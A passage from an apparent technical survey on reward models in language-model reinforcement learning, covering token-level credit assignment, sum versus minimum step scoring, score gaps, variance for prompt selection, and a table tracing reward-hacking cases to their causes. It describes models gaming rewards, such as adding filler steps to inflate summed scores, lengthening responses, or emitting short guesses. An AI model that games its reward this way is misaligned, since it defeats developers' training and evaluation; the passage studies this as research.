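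The formula ignores whether a token raised or lowered the step's score, so it doesn't identify which tokens were mistakes. A version that used the direction of the effect did worse, at 52.6%. The shares add up to one, so in a 50-token step where every token had the same effect, the second term would change each token's reward by only 1%. A gain of 3.2 points is surprisingly large for such a small average change, unless a few tokens account for most of the effect.

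The choice of process reward model mattered about as much as the division into tokens. Three such models gave 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0% with the same method. In a separate comparison on mathematics and code, average accuracy was 33.5% with final-answer rewards and 40.7% with Wu and colleagues' method. Two methods that take token rewards from log probability ratios, as implicit reward models do, reached 36.0% and 38.4%. PRIME, the weaker of the two, did worse than final-answer rewards on both code benchmarks.

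All these runs relied on checkable answers, and the study measured accuracy, not reward hacking. It also gave each token the reward for its own step, so it didn't test whether adding up step rewards encourages hacking or whether taking their minimum is safer.

Whether a response is scored by the sum of its step scores or by their minimum could affect what a language model learns. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a sum of 2.6 and a minimum of 0.8. An empty but harmless fourth step that scores 0.95 raises the sum to 3.55 and leaves the minimum unchanged. Even a mistaken step that scores 0.1 raises the sum to 2.7, but it lowers the minimum to 0.1. If step scores are positive, a language model can therefore raise the sum by adding steps, much as added text can never lower a MaxSim score with a causal encoder. With the minimum, every extra step risks lowering the score, so the model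 may learn to skip useful reasoning. Giving mistakes negative scores would reduce the incentive to add steps under the sum, but harmless filler would still raise it.

### Score gaps and variance

A larger gap between good and bad responses can speed up learning, depending on the training method. Suppose a language model chooses between two responses, with probability $p$ for the better one. Without normalization, the gradient of its expected reward with respect to its preference for that response is

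$$p(1-p)(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$$

When both responses are equally likely, a score gap of 2 gives a gradient of 0.5 and a gap of 0.02 gives 0.005. A language model can therefore learn slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues found wider score margins for scalar heads than for implicit reward models, which should help in this kind of training. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes most of that benefit, and the result then depends on whether the gap exceeds the noise.

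Variation in scores within a group can also help developers choose prompts. Nie and colleagues found that a low average reward does not reliably indicate a hard prompt, because scores are not comparable between prompts and often reflect the length of the conversation. They therefore also select prompts whose responses differ widely in score. SuperFlow, an image-generation method described by Liu and colleagues, draws more samples for such prompts. It used at most 56.3% of the training steps and improved results by 1.7% to 16.0% over standard GRPO for images, but it also changed how credit is divided among the steps of image generation.

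A reward model's errors can produce high variance, so high variance doesn't prove that the signal is useful. Low variance may increase the risk of reward hacking. HPSv2's scores varied less within groups than UnifiedReward's, and hacking appeared earlier with HPSv2, but this is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Tracing hacking to its cause

| Result | What changed between runs | Likely cause |
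|---|---|---|
| Longer responses with the vector model under SPPO and GPO | The scoring design | Design |
| Less darkening with win rates from UnifiedReward scores | The form of the reward | Use of the score |
| Shorter responses when GPRL normalizes each block separately | The normalization | Use of the score |
| Nine-token guesses at math problems | A second reward | Use: how the rewards were combined |
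| Pref-GRPO's lead with the pairwise model | The reward model, including its design and training | Undetermined |
| "Okay" and "galactic" in most responses | Only the number of training steps | Neither |
| The failed twelfth version of Meta's chat model | Several parts of a production system | Neither, as far as the evidence goes |

"Neither" means that the hacking appeared without any change of design or use, though another design might still have reduced it. Better training of the reward model can also help. For example, Zang's interaction distillation improved the resulting language models while keeping the scalar head.
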